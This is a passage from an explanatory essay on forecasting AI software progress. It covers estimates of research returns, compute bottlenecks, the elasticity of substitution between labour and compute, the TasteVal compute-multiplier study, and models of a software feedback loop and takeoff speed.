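Papers don't show how much compute researchers used. Ho and Whitfill therefore made another estimate for language models, based on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Assuming steady growth, they divided the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort:

1. OpenAI's spending on compute grew 3.7-fold a year, a continuous rate of 1.3.
2. Its staff grew 2.3-fold a year, a continuous rate of 0.85.
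3. In 2024, it spent about 1 billion dollars on research compute and 700 million on salaries, so compute's share was 59%. A fuller count, which leaves out staff who don't do research and includes pay in shares, raises this to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used the midpoint, 67%.
4. Effort therefore grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15. This is 3.2-fold a year.
5. Training efficiency improved threefold a year, a continuous rate of 1.1.
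6. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an $r$ of 0.96.

With staff as the only input, the same efficiency growth gives an $r$ of 1.1 / 0.85, or 1.3. Including compute lowers $r$ because compute grew faster than staff. The exact share matters little, because any share from 59% to 75% gives an $r$ between 0.93 and 0.99.

Other inputs affect $r$ more. The compute figure is in dollars, but chips have become cheaper. If the compute each dollar buys grew 1.3-fold per year, as in the price study that Tadepalli cites, effort grew at a rate of 1.33 instead of 1.15, and $r$ falls to 0.83. Replacing the threefold efficiency growth with the sixfold central estimate from Ho and colleagues would raise $r$.

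| What counts as effort | $r$ if efficiency grows threefold a year | $r$ if it grows sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Staff and compute spending | 0.96 | 1.6 |
| Staff and compute, adjusted for cheaper chips | 0.83 | 1.3 |

So counting compute can take $r$ below 1, but a different estimate of efficiency growth can bring it back above.

The figures in the last two rows describe what happens when staff and compute grow together. In a software feedback loop, only labour would grow. If compute accounts for two-thirds of effort, doubling labour alone raises effort by only a third of a doubling, and $r$ falls from 0.96 to about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill make the same cut to their estimates from papers, which lowers even the estimate for language models to about 0.6. The cut depends on a particular assumption about how well extra labour can make up for missing compute.

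### Which way do the errors push?

The estimates based on papers and authors are probably too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because compute was growing over the period they cover. That growth let researchers run more experiments each year, and some of their discoveries helped only because training runs were getting larger. It may also have kept supplying easy problems. According to Forethought's report, each new scale of computing let researchers try algorithms that nobody had been able to test before. The historical $r$ needs no correction for this in a forecast that assumes compute will keep growing as it did.

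Counting authors or papers to measure research effort could push $r$ either way, and the computer-vision estimate shows how large the effect can be. Efficiency doubled every nine months, and the simple ratio in Erdil and colleagues' data was 1.45, which implies that the number of authors nearly doubled every year. It could grow that fast because they counted only papers on both computer vision and deep learning, which few people combined in 2012. With Davidson's growth rate for AI researchers as a whole, 11% a year, the same progress would give an $r$ of about 9. That is surely too high, but 1.45 may be too low because people outside the narrow field also contributed.

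Ideas also move between fields. For instance, language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI has the same weakness, because the company builds on academic research. Staff and compute at universities have probably grown more slowly than at AI companies. Including them would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise $r$, unless academic ideas rarely work at the scale the companies need.

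Another omission makes $r$ too low. Most of the efficiency figures cover only the main phase of training and leave out *post-training* improvements, such as further training on specific skills, better prompts, and software that lets a model use tools. Forethought's report cites an analysis which found that a single such technique often helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, at least in particular areas. If training efficiency doubled four times while effort doubled three times, $r$ would be 1.3. A further fivefold gain from post-training over the same period would add 2.3 doublings and raise $r$ to 2.1.

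That correction applies more to some estimates than to others. The 4.5-month doubling time comes from benchmark scores of finished models, and those scores already reflect much of the models' post-training. Adding further progress for post-training to that figure would count some of it twice.

### Do efficiency and capability have separate returns?

A single $r$ also treats better AI researchers as equivalent to a larger number of worse ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The October 2026 paper therefore separates progress in *efficiency* (how much research a unit of compute can do on tasks that AI already performs) from progress in *capability* (the share of research tasks that AI can perform).

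In Tadepalli's model, reducing the compute AI needs and expanding the range of tasks it can do cannot substitute for each other. If AI needs less compute to run but learns no new tasks, people still have to do the remaining tasks, which limits the speed of research. For example, if AI could do half of all research tasks in unlimited quantities, research could go at most about six times as fast as with the human staff alone. If AI learns new tasks but needs as much compute to run as before, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so the total amount of AI labour does not increase. Software progress can keep accelerating by itself only if the returns to effort exceed 1 for both kinds of improvement.

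The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of staff. Tadepalli averaged four estimates of efficiency growth, giving half the weight to the price study and a sixth to each of the others, which include the very slow rate from Gundlach and colleagues. The weighted average is 0.92 a year. Staff grew at 0.86 a year, so the efficiency return is 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli used METR's time horizon instead:

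$$r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_E}$$

- $g_h$ is the growth rate of the time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. That is a continuous rate of 1.93 a year.
- $s$ is the part of this growth that comes from better software instead of more training compute, which Tadepalli puts at 46%.
- $k$ describes how work is spread between short and long tasks (it is unrelated to the $k$ for compute above). At the value used, 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.
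- $\sigma$ describes how easily more work on some tasks can make up for less on others. Here it is 0.61, unlike the S-shaped curve that the same letter stood for earlier.
- $g_E$ is the growth rate of staff, 0.86.

The capability return is about 3.5. Each doubling of effort would then make AI about 2.1 times as efficient and raise by about 11-fold the limit that the remaining human tasks place on research. By these figures, efficiency is much more likely than capability to hold back a software feedback loop.

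The efficiency return is only just above 1, and small changes push it below 1. It falls to 0.8 if effort includes compute, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, and rises to about 2 if efficiency grows sixfold a year.

The capability return looks safer, but it depends on little evidence. The value of $k$ comes from 15 tasks that take people between four and 18.5 hours, whereas real research projects can last months. Fitting $k$ to all the tasks longer than one hour lowers the capability return to about 1.4. There is no direct estimate of $\sigma$. If extra work on some tasks can't make up for any shortage on others, $\sigma$ is zero, which alone also lowers the return to about 1.4. Both changes together lower it to about 0.5.

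Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges based on published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, and the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%. The 49% depends on how Tadepalli chose the ranges, and the model ignores the compute needed for experiments, so the figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The simulations are more useful for deciding what to measure next. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both returns exceed 1, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

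### Which experiments could narrow the range?

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of the same historical data will add little, since it can't easily separate causes that changed together. They suggest experiments that change one thing at a time:

- **Compute budgets.** An AI company could give randomly chosen researchers larger or smaller amounts of compute and compare how many improvements they find. If those with little compute do nearly as well, extra AI researchers could achieve a lot on a fixed stock of chips.
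- **Scale.** Researchers could check whether improvements discovered in small training runs still help in large ones. If they do, cheap experiments can replace many expensive ones.
- **Data.** Training with the same algorithms on older and newer data would show how much of the measured progress in algorithms really came from better data. If most of it did, a software feedback loop would be less certain, although AI systems can also help to produce and select data.

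Chess offers a cheaper test of how much software progress depends on hardware. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes running old and new chess programs on both old and new machines. The old program would be the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship, and the old machine would be similar to those used at the time. The new program would be a recent tournament-winning version of Stockfish on the new machine and, on the old one, whichever modern program works best on a very small computer. If the modern program's advantage is much smaller on the old machine, part of what looks like better software was adaptation to bigger computers. Language models may depend on scale more or less than chess programs do, so the result would only be suggestive for AI.

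Only a few companies can afford to test AI methods in training runs of the largest size. Those companies also have the spending records needed to calculate $r$ properly. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring them to report key figures on their research. They say a better estimate of $r$ needs data on how the companies divide their spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

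## Can more researchers speed progress if compute does not grow with them?

Suppose the ditch has ten diggers with ten shovels, and 990 more diggers arrive empty-handed. By working in shifts, they could keep the shovels in use around the clock and triple the pace. After that, the newcomers could sharpen blades, cart away soil or look for softer ground, but a thousand people with ten shovels probably won't dig a hundred times as fast as ten people did.

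AI research may soon have the same problem. A company could run millions of AI systems as researchers, but the supply of chips for testing their ideas would grow much more slowly. Ho and Whitfill's lower estimate of $r$ for this case depends on one assumption about how well labour can replace compute. Other assumptions give anything from almost no speed-up to a very large one.

### Labour, compute and the elasticity of substitution

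Economists describe such problems with a production function, which gives the output from any combination of inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard one:

$$E = \left(\gamma X^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $E$ is research effort, $X$ is experiment compute, $L$ is labour and $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. The *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will use about $\sigma$% more compute per worker. If $\sigma$ is zero, the company needs compute and labour in fixed proportions, like one shovel per digger.

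For example, suppose labour and compute have equal weight and are each scaled to equal 1 today. If labour rises to 100 while compute stays at 1, effort rises to $(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{100})^2$, or about 30, with easy substitution ($\sigma = 2$). With poor substitution ($\sigma = \tfrac12$), it rises to $1/(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{100})$, or just under 2.

| $\sigma$ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
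|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the remaining software research would take ten years at today's pace. If research speeds up in proportion to effort, 100 times the labour would finish it in four months if labour substitutes easily for compute, and in five years if it substitutes poorly. Crowding (a $\lambda$ below 1) would lengthen both times.

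Ho and Whitfill assumed $\sigma = 1$, which reduces the formula to $X^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. They gave compute a weight of two-thirds, so with compute fixed, 100 times the labour gives only 4.6 times the effort.

The value of $\sigma$ also affects whether a software feedback loop can keep accelerating. Whitfill and Wu show that if $\sigma$ is above 1, it can do so when $r$ is above 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps effort, and the loop can accelerate indefinitely only if proportional gains get easier as the technology advances. They consider it fairly implausible that gains get easier, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

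### What did AI companies do as chips got cheaper?

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. If companies minimise their costs, the production function implies that

$$\ln\frac{X}{L} = \sigma\ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

where $w$ is the wage and $p$ is the price of a unit of compute. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to pay, and compute per employee rose even faster. The estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.58, which means that each halving of compute's relative price went with about six times as much compute per employee. At that value, 100 times the labour would give about 35 times the effort in the example above.

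They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of $\sigma$ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

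The two versions of the model give opposite answers because training runs have grown faster than chips have become cheaper. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while the largest training run grows a thousandfold. An experiment at 1% of that run's scale then costs 100 times as much as before. If a company keeps running the same number of these experiments per researcher, compute will take up a growing share of its budget. In the first version, the company seems to be replacing people with cheap compute, while in the second it is paying more for experiments it can't do without.

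The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. (By the figures given earlier, OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute that year as its final training runs.) A wrong ratio would not matter if the true one never changed. But a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed either, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it did. Assuming a constant ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which leaves little for wages and chip prices to explain.

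The first estimate is also uncertain. It fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the dividing line.

### The abacus objection

The production function treats labour and compute alike, so if poor substitution limits the value of extra researchers, it also limits the value of extra chips. This gives absurd results in extreme cases. Suppose an AI company had today's staff, but its only computer was a man with an abacus. With a $\sigma$ of one half and equal weights, the formula implies that unlimited computing power could at most double the company's rate of progress. For a company with today's chips and one slow researcher, it implies the same limit on the gains from hiring.

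There is also historical evidence for this objection. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 essay, points out that the compute used in AI research had grown more than ten-millionfold since AlexNet in 2012, while the research workforce had grown far less. If the two were poor substitutes, the shortage of people should by now have made extra chips almost worthless, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on them, but that share has grown.

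Davidson, who had used a simple model of this kind, found the historical argument compelling and concluded that anyone using that model should set $\sigma$ above about 0.83. At that value, with equal weights, 100 times the labour gives six times the effort, and unlimited labour gives 32 times.

But he didn't accept the abacus example itself. In that company, another researcher would be worth nothing and everyone would know that compute was the bottleneck, so a formula that weights both inputs equally would be the wrong one. Today's companies pay researchers very high salaries, and those researchers still ask for more compute, so both inputs seem valuable.

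Davidson's other reply was that the input that matters may be the number of near-frontier experiments, which hasn't grown ten-millionfold. He guessed that it had shrunk slightly over the decade. The historical argument is much weaker against this version, but he still found it hard to believe that extra labour would stop helping just above the current human level.

So the disagreement is largely about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, and it's hard to see how anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on a model as weak as OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019. But the transformer has remained useful as models have grown enormously.

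A company short of compute could also train smaller models. A reply in the discussion of *Slow corporations* estimates that training with a thousandth of the compute would set the company back a little over four years of algorithmic progress. A company whose algorithms improved 20 times as fast would make that up in two and a half months, provided the smaller models were capable enough for the experiments to be informative.

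The stock of chips may not stay fixed. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which AI also automates some work outside software and higher output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

### The slow corporation

*Slow corporations* also offers a way to estimate the speed-up without choosing a production function. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute, measured in years of running one Nvidia H100 chip.

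| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | the median at a leading AI company | the usual mix at a leading company | the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

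AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year.

SlowCorp would presumably make much less algorithmic progress than NormalCorp, which by the essay's guess could match it in at most about a tenth of its year. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp increases working time by another 50 times and staff by an even larger factor, so it should make progress at least roughly ten times as fast. The essay's best guess is about 20 times.

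The second staff increase is larger than the first to allow for crowding. If $\lambda$ is 0.7 for the first increase and 0.3 for the second, multiplying staff by five and then by 50 multiplies the pace by a little over three each time.

One possible objection is that AI companies may already have about as much labour as their compute can use, so losing labour would hurt them far more than adding it would help. Similarly, a farm with a hundredth of its usual water will grow far less wheat, but one with a hundred times as much will hardly grow more. The essay questions this objection because the ratio of labour to compute has changed so much since 2012. It also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans. An ordinary human company would look to them much like AutomatedCorp, and they would be wrong to expect little benefit from its faster researchers. Anyone who thinks that researchers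 faster than humans would barely help needs to explain why the benefits would stop at the speed of human thought.

The best objection seems to be one commenter's point that SlowCorp is slow partly because it uses the wrong methods. It has 625,000 chips per researcher, and it can't finish a normal large training run in a week. If AI companies had always had so few people and so many chips, they would have automated far more of the experimental work and designed training runs that finish in a day. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by less than it first appears, and AutomatedCorp would gain correspondingly less. The commenter had no intuition about how fast such a company would be, and it isn't clear that anyone has a basis for one.

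Another commenter thought that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that a tenfold speed-up was more likely than a 20-fold one. The reply was that AutomatedCorp's staff are also much faster. Even with a $\lambda$ of 0.4, 50 times the staff is equivalent to about a fivefold increase in speed, much less than the 50-fold increase in how fast each one works.

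### Limits that more chips would not remove

Some research would remain slow even with plenty of compute. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) starts from the premise that a second team discovering the same algorithm adds almost nothing, whereas a second identical factory doubles robot output.

*AgentRxiv* (2025) gives a small example of duplicated work among teams of AI agents that wrote research papers and shared them with one another. One team working alone wrote 40 papers and reached 78.2% accuracy on the task it was trying to improve. Three teams working in parallel wrote 120 papers and reached 79.8%. They passed each milestone sooner, but they sometimes tested similar ideas before they could see one another's results.

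Researchers also have to keep up with what others find. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models a field in which people either make advances or learn about existing ones. As the field grows, each person spends more time learning, and the speed of progress rises only with the square root of the number of researchers. This is the same crowding penalty as in the ditch example, explained here by the time spent learning, but it is a theoretical result rather than a measured one.

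The penalty may also get worse as the workforce grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a growing population of AI researchers could divide up the easily separated tasks first, leaving work that is harder to share. A $\lambda$ estimated from today's research teams would then be too high for a workforce of millions.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) draws on two older rules about dividing work. Under Amdahl's law, from computing, the part of a job that must happen in sequence limits how much faster the whole can go. If that part is 10%, even unlimited workers can't make the job more than ten times as fast. Under Brooks's law, from software engineering, the burden of communication grows with the square of a team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a thousand form about 500,000.

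The AI alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen expects the sequential part to be large. He argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that AGI will probably require several fundamental ideas about intelligence, many of which must come in order. He accepts Shulman's argument that rapid growth in inputs makes a breakthrough more likely, but only if all the necessary inputs are growing. He thinks the number of people doing deep, original thinking about intelligence has grown only a little.

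Benson-Tilsen's point that extra people hardly help with sequential steps is about the number of researchers. If a chain of ten insights takes one person ten years, a hundred people may need nearly as long, but someone who thinks 50 times as fast could do it in about ten weeks if the work is all thinking. His argument is therefore stronger against forecasts that rely on huge numbers of AI researchers than against those that rely on their speed. It would apply to both if AI systems couldn't produce such insights at any speed.

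But faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run. Suppose a research project takes four weeks of thinking and coding and then six weeks of training. Researchers who work 50 times as fast would still need just over six weeks. A company can spread the training over more chips, but some calculations have to wait for earlier ones. The slow-corporation argument leaves out this problem. In 50 years, AutomatedCorp could train a model for five years on 50,000 chips. A real company would have to do the same training in about five weeks on 2.5 million chips, which may not be possible.

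Trammell argues that such limits call for a different equation. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. But with a constant $\lambda$ of one half, a million times as many researchers would always make progress a thousand times as fast, and a large enough workforce could achieve any speed. He proposes that useful effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers or the technology for dividing and recombining their work, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents.

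If AI automates research, the outcome in his model depends on how fast this coordinating technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the supply of research effort, the usual models still apply.
- If it improves more slowly than the supply of effort but faster than the technology under study, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

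Nobody has measured which case applies to AI. AI systems could be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results directly. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time improvement. But copies tend to think alike, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, to larger and larger groups of AI agents for a fixed time to see when additional agents stop helping.

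### Can better experiments stand in for more compute?

A team with limited compute can still make faster progress if it chooses better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested whether AI systems can save compute this way. They wrote eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The system under test described each experiment and interpreted the results, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, did the programming. This kept coding skill out of the comparison as far as possible. Each run had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

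Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two people tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A system that matched the best expert's final score after 20 hours instead of 40 would get a "compute multiplier" of 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results doubled about every 15 months throughout. Recent models have therefore improved faster at reaching a good result with fewer resources than at producing a better one.

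A multiplier of this kind could matter a great deal if labour and compute are poor substitutes. If $\sigma$ is one half, unlimited labour can only double research effort, because compute limits the number of experiments. Researchers who learn 2.3 times as much from each hour of compute raise that ceiling from 2 to 4.6 times the original effort. In this case, the quality of the AI researchers matters more to a forecast than the number the company can run.

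Extra thinking may also save some compute. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments. It began to write down numerical predictions, decide in advance when to abandon an experiment, and search the literature more widely. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain. The total cost of a run rose by 53%.

A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best model's error was about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the smallest error that random variation allows. If models keep improving at the current rate, they will close 90% of that gap by late 2030, so most experiments will probably remain necessary for some years.

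The tasks leave out much of what makes AI research hard. Someone else had already chosen the problem, and a reliable score usually arrived within ten minutes. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, an essay sceptical of rapid takeoff, argues that AI systems are good at pursuing this kind of narrow signal. It describes real research as much messier, with people poking around in data and launching large training runs on a hunch. It also argues that companies short of compute are unlikely to give AI researchers billions of dollars' worth of it.

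Jaffe and Sherburn partly tested the first of these points by hiding the scoring method in four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. The experts never attempted these harder versions, so the comparison is unfair to the models, and four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop. Both multipliers fell by a little over half, which suggests that progress on messy problems started from a lower level but gives no sign that it is slower.

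None of the 540 classified final submissions contained a newly invented component. Most either tuned a known method or combined several. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so the tasks may not require invention. But if AI progress eventually depends on new ideas of the kind Benson-Tilsen has in mind, we can't infer much from these results about how soon AI systems will produce them.

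The test also used a single chip, so a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time, not with half as many chips. Jaffe and Sherburn think the advantage of AI systems is probably growing faster at large companies, which run many experiments at once, but they didn't measure this.

The AI Futures Model projects AI progress from compute, coding ability and research taste (skill at choosing problems and experiments). Putting the study's measured growth rate into the model moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. The study calls this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the recent pace continues, that research taste improves just as fast, and that gains on one chip carry over to research at the largest scale.

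## What happens to takeoff when AI supplies the research effort?

So far, the size of the ditch crew has depended on how many people someone decided to hire. Suppose instead that the ditch waters farmland and the harvest feeds the diggers, with every 100 metres of ditch supporting one digger. The crew then grows in proportion to the ditch, so a forecaster has to project effort and output together.

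With 100 metres dug and each digger adding 10 metres a year, the ditch grows by 10% a year. It reaches 1,000 metres after 23 years, compared with 90 for a digger working alone. If the diggers crowd one another, so that their combined pace rises only with the square root of their number, the job takes 43 years and growth slows from 10% a year to 3%. If instead there is no crowding and the ground gets easier, so that each digger's speed doubles each time the ditch quadruples in length, the job takes 14 years and growth speeds up to 32% a year.

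AI research would follow the same pattern if AI systems did all of it. Better software would let the same chips do more research, which would produce still better software. Chan and colleagues note that older technologies have such loops too, since better computer chips run better tools for designing chips. But in the software loop, AI could come to do all of the work. A company can also start using improved software almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

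### When does the loop accelerate?

If $A$ measures how efficiently AI systems run, doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to $A$, or $E = kA$, where $k$ is a constant. Better training is a harder case, because it gives a company more capable AI systems instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that effort still rises in proportion, but call this potentially questionable. Putting $kA$ in place of $E$ in the law of motion gives

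$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}(kA)^{\lambda} = k^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$g_A = k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The return to extra labour on a fixed stock of chips is $r$. If $r$ is above 1, which means $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, the growth rate rises as software improves. If $r$ equals 1, growth is steady. If $r$ is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

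The threshold is at 1 because automation initially multiplies the growth rate of research effort by $r$. While people supplied the effort, it grew at a steady rate and software improved $r$ times as fast. Once AI supplies the effort, effort grows as fast as software does. If $r$ is 1.4, effort begins to grow 1.4 times as fast as before, software speeds up in response, and effort speeds up again. If $r$ is 0.7, effort grows more slowly than before, and progress slows down.

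Cunningham and colleagues point out that machines able to design better machines wouldn't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, though the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that they "unquestionably" would. If $r$ is 0.7, each machine designs a better one, but progress still slows down.

Each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$, so we can add up how long a series of doublings takes. The table covers nine doublings, a 512-fold improvement. It assumes the first takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency.

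| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | $r$ | Ninth doubling takes | All nine take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.4 | 16 days | 17 months |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.4 | 46 days | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 months | 40 months |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.7 | 2 years | 9 years |

The first row is the calculation by Chan and colleagues, who averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI. By the end, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's rate takes about five weeks.

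A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is hard to believe, though. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. The second row keeps the same $r$ but halves both $\lambda$ and $\beta$, and the nine doublings take eight months longer. So $r$ determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly.

If the recent trend continued, the nine doublings would take 40 months. With the loop, they could take anywhere from 17 months to nine years. The last row is slower than the trend because in that case the growth in staff and chips that sustained the trend has stopped. Even this weak loop speeds up progress considerably, since with a $\beta$ of 1 and no growth in effort, nine doublings would take about 190 years.

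The equation must eventually fail in the first row's case, because infinitely many doublings would fit into 19 months if they kept getting shorter at the same rate. Chan and colleagues note that $r$ must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits. They add that economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates considered here.

### A jump in effort is not the same as acceleration

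All the cases in the table start from today's pace. But AI systems that could do all of AI research would probably supply far more effort than the people they replaced, so progress would jump when they arrived. This jump doesn't require $r$ to be above 1, though the later acceleration does.

An older argument leaves no room for a jump. *Why AI may not foom*, an essay written no later than 2012, reasons that an AI system equal to all the world's AI researchers would make discoveries only as fast as they do. The essay imagines that such a system arrives in 2080, after 80 years of research. In its first year it would add one more year's worth, an improvement of 1 part in 80, and by the essay's calculation it would take about 58 years to double the quality of its own software. (At that rate, the figure should be nearer 55.)

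The first step is right, since equal effort produces equal progress. But the 58-year figure is projected from the past rate of progress, which counts every calendar year of research equally, however many people were working. At the recent pace of AI software progress, a system that only matched all human researchers would double its efficiency in 4.5 months. The essay also accepts that twice the hardware would make the system improve itself twice as fast. The size of the jump therefore depends on how many chips are available when AI can match all human researchers. If matching them takes every chip in the world, there is no jump, but if it takes a tenth of the chips, the rest can add nine times as much effort.

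Tomasik reports a different argument, made by Hanson, that faster minds would give the economy a one-time boost but not necessarily a higher growth rate afterwards. For AI software, what happens after the boost depends on $r$. Suppose automation makes research eight times as fast. If $r$ is exactly 1, software keeps improving eight times as fast as before. If $r$ is below 1, the advantage fades, much as Hanson expected, and if $r$ is above 1, the advantage grows.

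An advantage may be very large before it wears off. With an eightfold jump, the nine doublings in the last row of the table take 13 months instead of nine years, although by the end progress is only about 1.2 times as fast as today. Those 13 months are less time than the first row takes without a jump. So evidence that $r$ is below 1 would not rule out a short takeoff. Tomasik likewise thought that even a one-time boost could radically shift the balance of power between people and machines.

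He was less convinced that anything special happens when AI begins to improve itself. People have so far been improving systems much less intelligent than they are, which should be easier than improving an equal. Human-level AI would have no designer more intelligent than itself to copy from, just as a market leader has no competitor ahead of it to imitate. This would appear in the equation as a rise in $\beta$ near the human level. Estimates of $r$ from earlier years couldn't reveal such a rise, so its possibility is a reason to expect slower progress than those estimates imply.

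### How large could the two effects be?

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), simulated both effects. Their simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900. The stock of chips stays fixed from then on, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. They ran the simulation many times, drawing four inputs at random from these ranges:

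| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research labour | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Improvement left before software reaches its limits, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of pace from doubling the number of researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The speed-up is far below 900 because researchers crowd one another and compete for chips. In one simple calculation, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having each think 30 times as fast makes it another 5.5 times as fast, or about 15 times as fast in total. Five AI researchers surveyed estimated overall speed-ups of between 2 and 20, with an average of 5. If software accounts for half of AI progress, that average means software would improve 10 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because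 earlier AI systems will already have found the easiest improvements.

Their figure for returns is $\lambda\alpha/\beta$, where $\alpha$ is labour's share of research effort. This is lower than the plain ratio $\lambda/\beta$, but the threshold for acceleration is still 1. They started with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, doubled it because better training makes AI systems more capable as well as cheaper, and raised it to about 4 to account for post-training. Then they lowered it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scale of hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because returns probably worsen as software matures. Each step involves a good deal of judgement. Without the doubling for capability, the same steps would give 0.6, and in the median case progress would slow down from the start.

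The distance to the limits is even more speculative. Davidson and Houlden guessed that training the first such AI systems would take about $10^{28}$ operations, compared with roughly $10^{24}$ for everything a person learns in a lifetime. Matching human learning would therefore allow a 10,000-fold improvement in efficiency, give or take a factor of 100. They added another four to ten orders of magnitude for ways AI could learn better than people, such as studying only relevant material and having much more of it. Developers have recently gained about one order of magnitude a year from better software and more compute combined, so each order of magnitude counts as one year of progress.

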